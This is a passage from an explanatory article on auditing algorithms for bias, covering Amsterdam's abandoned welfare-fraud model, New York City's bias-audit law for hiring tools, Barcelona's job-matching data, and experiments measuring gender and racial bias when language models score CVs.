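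Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. Their mistakes followed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The reweighted data gave the model less basis for associating errors with features that are more common among migrants.

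This worked on the old applications. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to flag blameless parents than blameless people without children, and this gap widened too. The city had not checked its results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

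In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people than the city had intended and, according to Lighthouse Reports, was hardly better than caseworkers at finding errors. The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

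The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method, false positives fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody knew what caseworkers would have done with the same applications.

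"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the gap between men and women. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, it would have wrongly flagged 22 per cent more women than men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one in nine pilots. To rule out a gap of this size, a city has to run several thousand people's applications through a model it does not yet trust.

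Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has established why the bias reversed. The project's managers asked for about another year of testing. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Amsterdam had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It also gave up a projected saving of €2.4 million a year.

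### The council that said no

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had objected 20 months earlier. It first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021, and its criticism led the designers to drop several variables, including age. But in March 2022 it advised the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

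The city was trying to make the software fair, but the council questioned whether software should do this job at all. A successful pilot would not have answered that objection. De Zwart later proposed using the same skills to look for people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied.

Amsterdam's caution owed much to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, without the bias testing that Amsterdam later did. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam, which used a model to score welfare recipients, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.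 Amsterdam's tests did not produce a fair model, but they exposed the problem after a few months and 1,600 applications.

### New York's audit law

New York City chose to regulate employers' automated systems through public disclosure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that must include a test for disparate impact.

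The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio. Lawmakers expected publicity and the risk of lawsuits under other laws to push employers towards fairer tools.

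Few employers published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports containing 116 audits after a search of more than a year. These covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies.

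Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Auditors also told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Doing so can be rational, because a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day may cost less than a lawsuit would.

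The enforcing agency did little to change this calculation. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Three quarters of the staff's test complaints by telephone never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

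### What an impact ratio leaves out

Wright and colleagues collected 386 published ratios and found only nine below the four-fifths mark of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger sample, counted audits instead of ratios and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit reports many ratios, so a large share of audits can contain a low one even when few ratios are low overall.

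Missing data make the ratios much less certain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, there might be another 50 applicants who did not state their sex, besides the 100 men and 100 women. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same make-up as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which mostly affects Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

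The rule for scores can hide a serious disparity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet an employer that interviews the top 20 will see no women. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) of the audit firm Holistic AI warned in *Local Law 144* that comparing groups at the median cannot reliably detect bias.

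Some ratios may not describe the employer's own hiring. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or use artificial test data where real records are scarce. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which favors no group, so the results provide no information about the tool.

An impact ratio also cannot show whether a tool measures anything the job requires. The law does not cover age or disability, two of the three grounds of discrimination alleged in *Mobley v. Workday*.

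An audit of a hiring tool alone can miss disparities in the wider process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies through a public employment agency in Barcelona that used commercial search software and human analysts. Overall, men and women fared equally well. But for mid-salary jobs, women's impact ratio for reaching the shortlist was 0.79, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. No candidates aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although people that age make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce, and a ratio calculated from those records could not reveal their absence. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, so some of the gaps among those who did appear may reflect differences in qualifications.

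### Language models that read CVs

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to score CVs. Researchers test these models by changing only the name on a CV and comparing the answers. Several such experiments have produced conflicting results about which applicants are disadvantaged.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. On the whole, the models favoured women but gave Black men lower scores than similar white men. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

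In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, also from 2025, Karvonen and Marks tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. They added realistic details to the instructions, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10 per cent. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points then appeared in interview rates, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

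In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found the opposite. The three models they tested ranked CVs by how closely the text matched a job description, and favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests and women's names in only 11 per cent.

The tasks differ enough to explain much of this. Wilson and Caliskan's models measured how similar texts were, whereas chatbots are trained further on how to answer people, which may make them favour groups that have faced discrimination. Results also depend on whether a model is asked to choose between CVs or score them. In David Rozado's 2025 experiment, 22 models chose the woman's CV from a matched pair about 57 per cent of the time, but the gap almost disappeared when they scored each CV separately. They also tended to prefer whichever CV came first.

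The size of the gap also depends on the employer's cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread (standard deviation) for both sexes, and a model raises women's average by a tenth of that spread.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Men's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.77 |

The same small bias would easily pass New York's median test but fail the four-fifths rule at an employer that accepts one man in a hundred.

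The easiest remedy is to tell a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions worked in simple tests but failed once the tests included realistic details. They had more success identifying the patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to race and sex, and neutralising them while the models read each CV. This cut the gaps between groups to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1, with little loss of general ability. Only someone with access to a model's internals can do this, so an employer that rents a commercial model has to rely on the vendor.

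This is a more thorough form of fairness through unawareness. It stops a model from reacting to a name, or to a college that suggests the applicant's race, but it does not help an applicant whose CV is thinner because of past discrimination.

Tests with artificial CVs can isolate the effect of a name on a model's output, but they don't predict well who will get the job. Real CVs differ in much more than the name, employers set their own cut-offs, and recruiters may not follow the model's recommendation. All the models named here date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different biases. An employer would learn more by testing its current model with its own instructions and job descriptions, then checking the results for real applicants.

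### Who could stop the system?

Amsterdam's false positive shares were equal on old applications but not on new ones, and measurements elsewhere are no more stable. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year would have been inaccurate for the other. New York requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period.

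When a measure fails, someone needs the evidence and the authority to act on it. Groot Wassink had both. The Participation Council could only advise, and the elected city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin. Barcelona's agency could have stopped using its search software, but the vendor had not told it how the software ranked candidates or whether anyone had tested it for bias.

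In New York the decision rests almost entirely with employers. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. Another removed an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8 and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the enforcing agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

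When Amsterdam stopped using its system, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whose mistakes, by the city's own analysis, fall more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.
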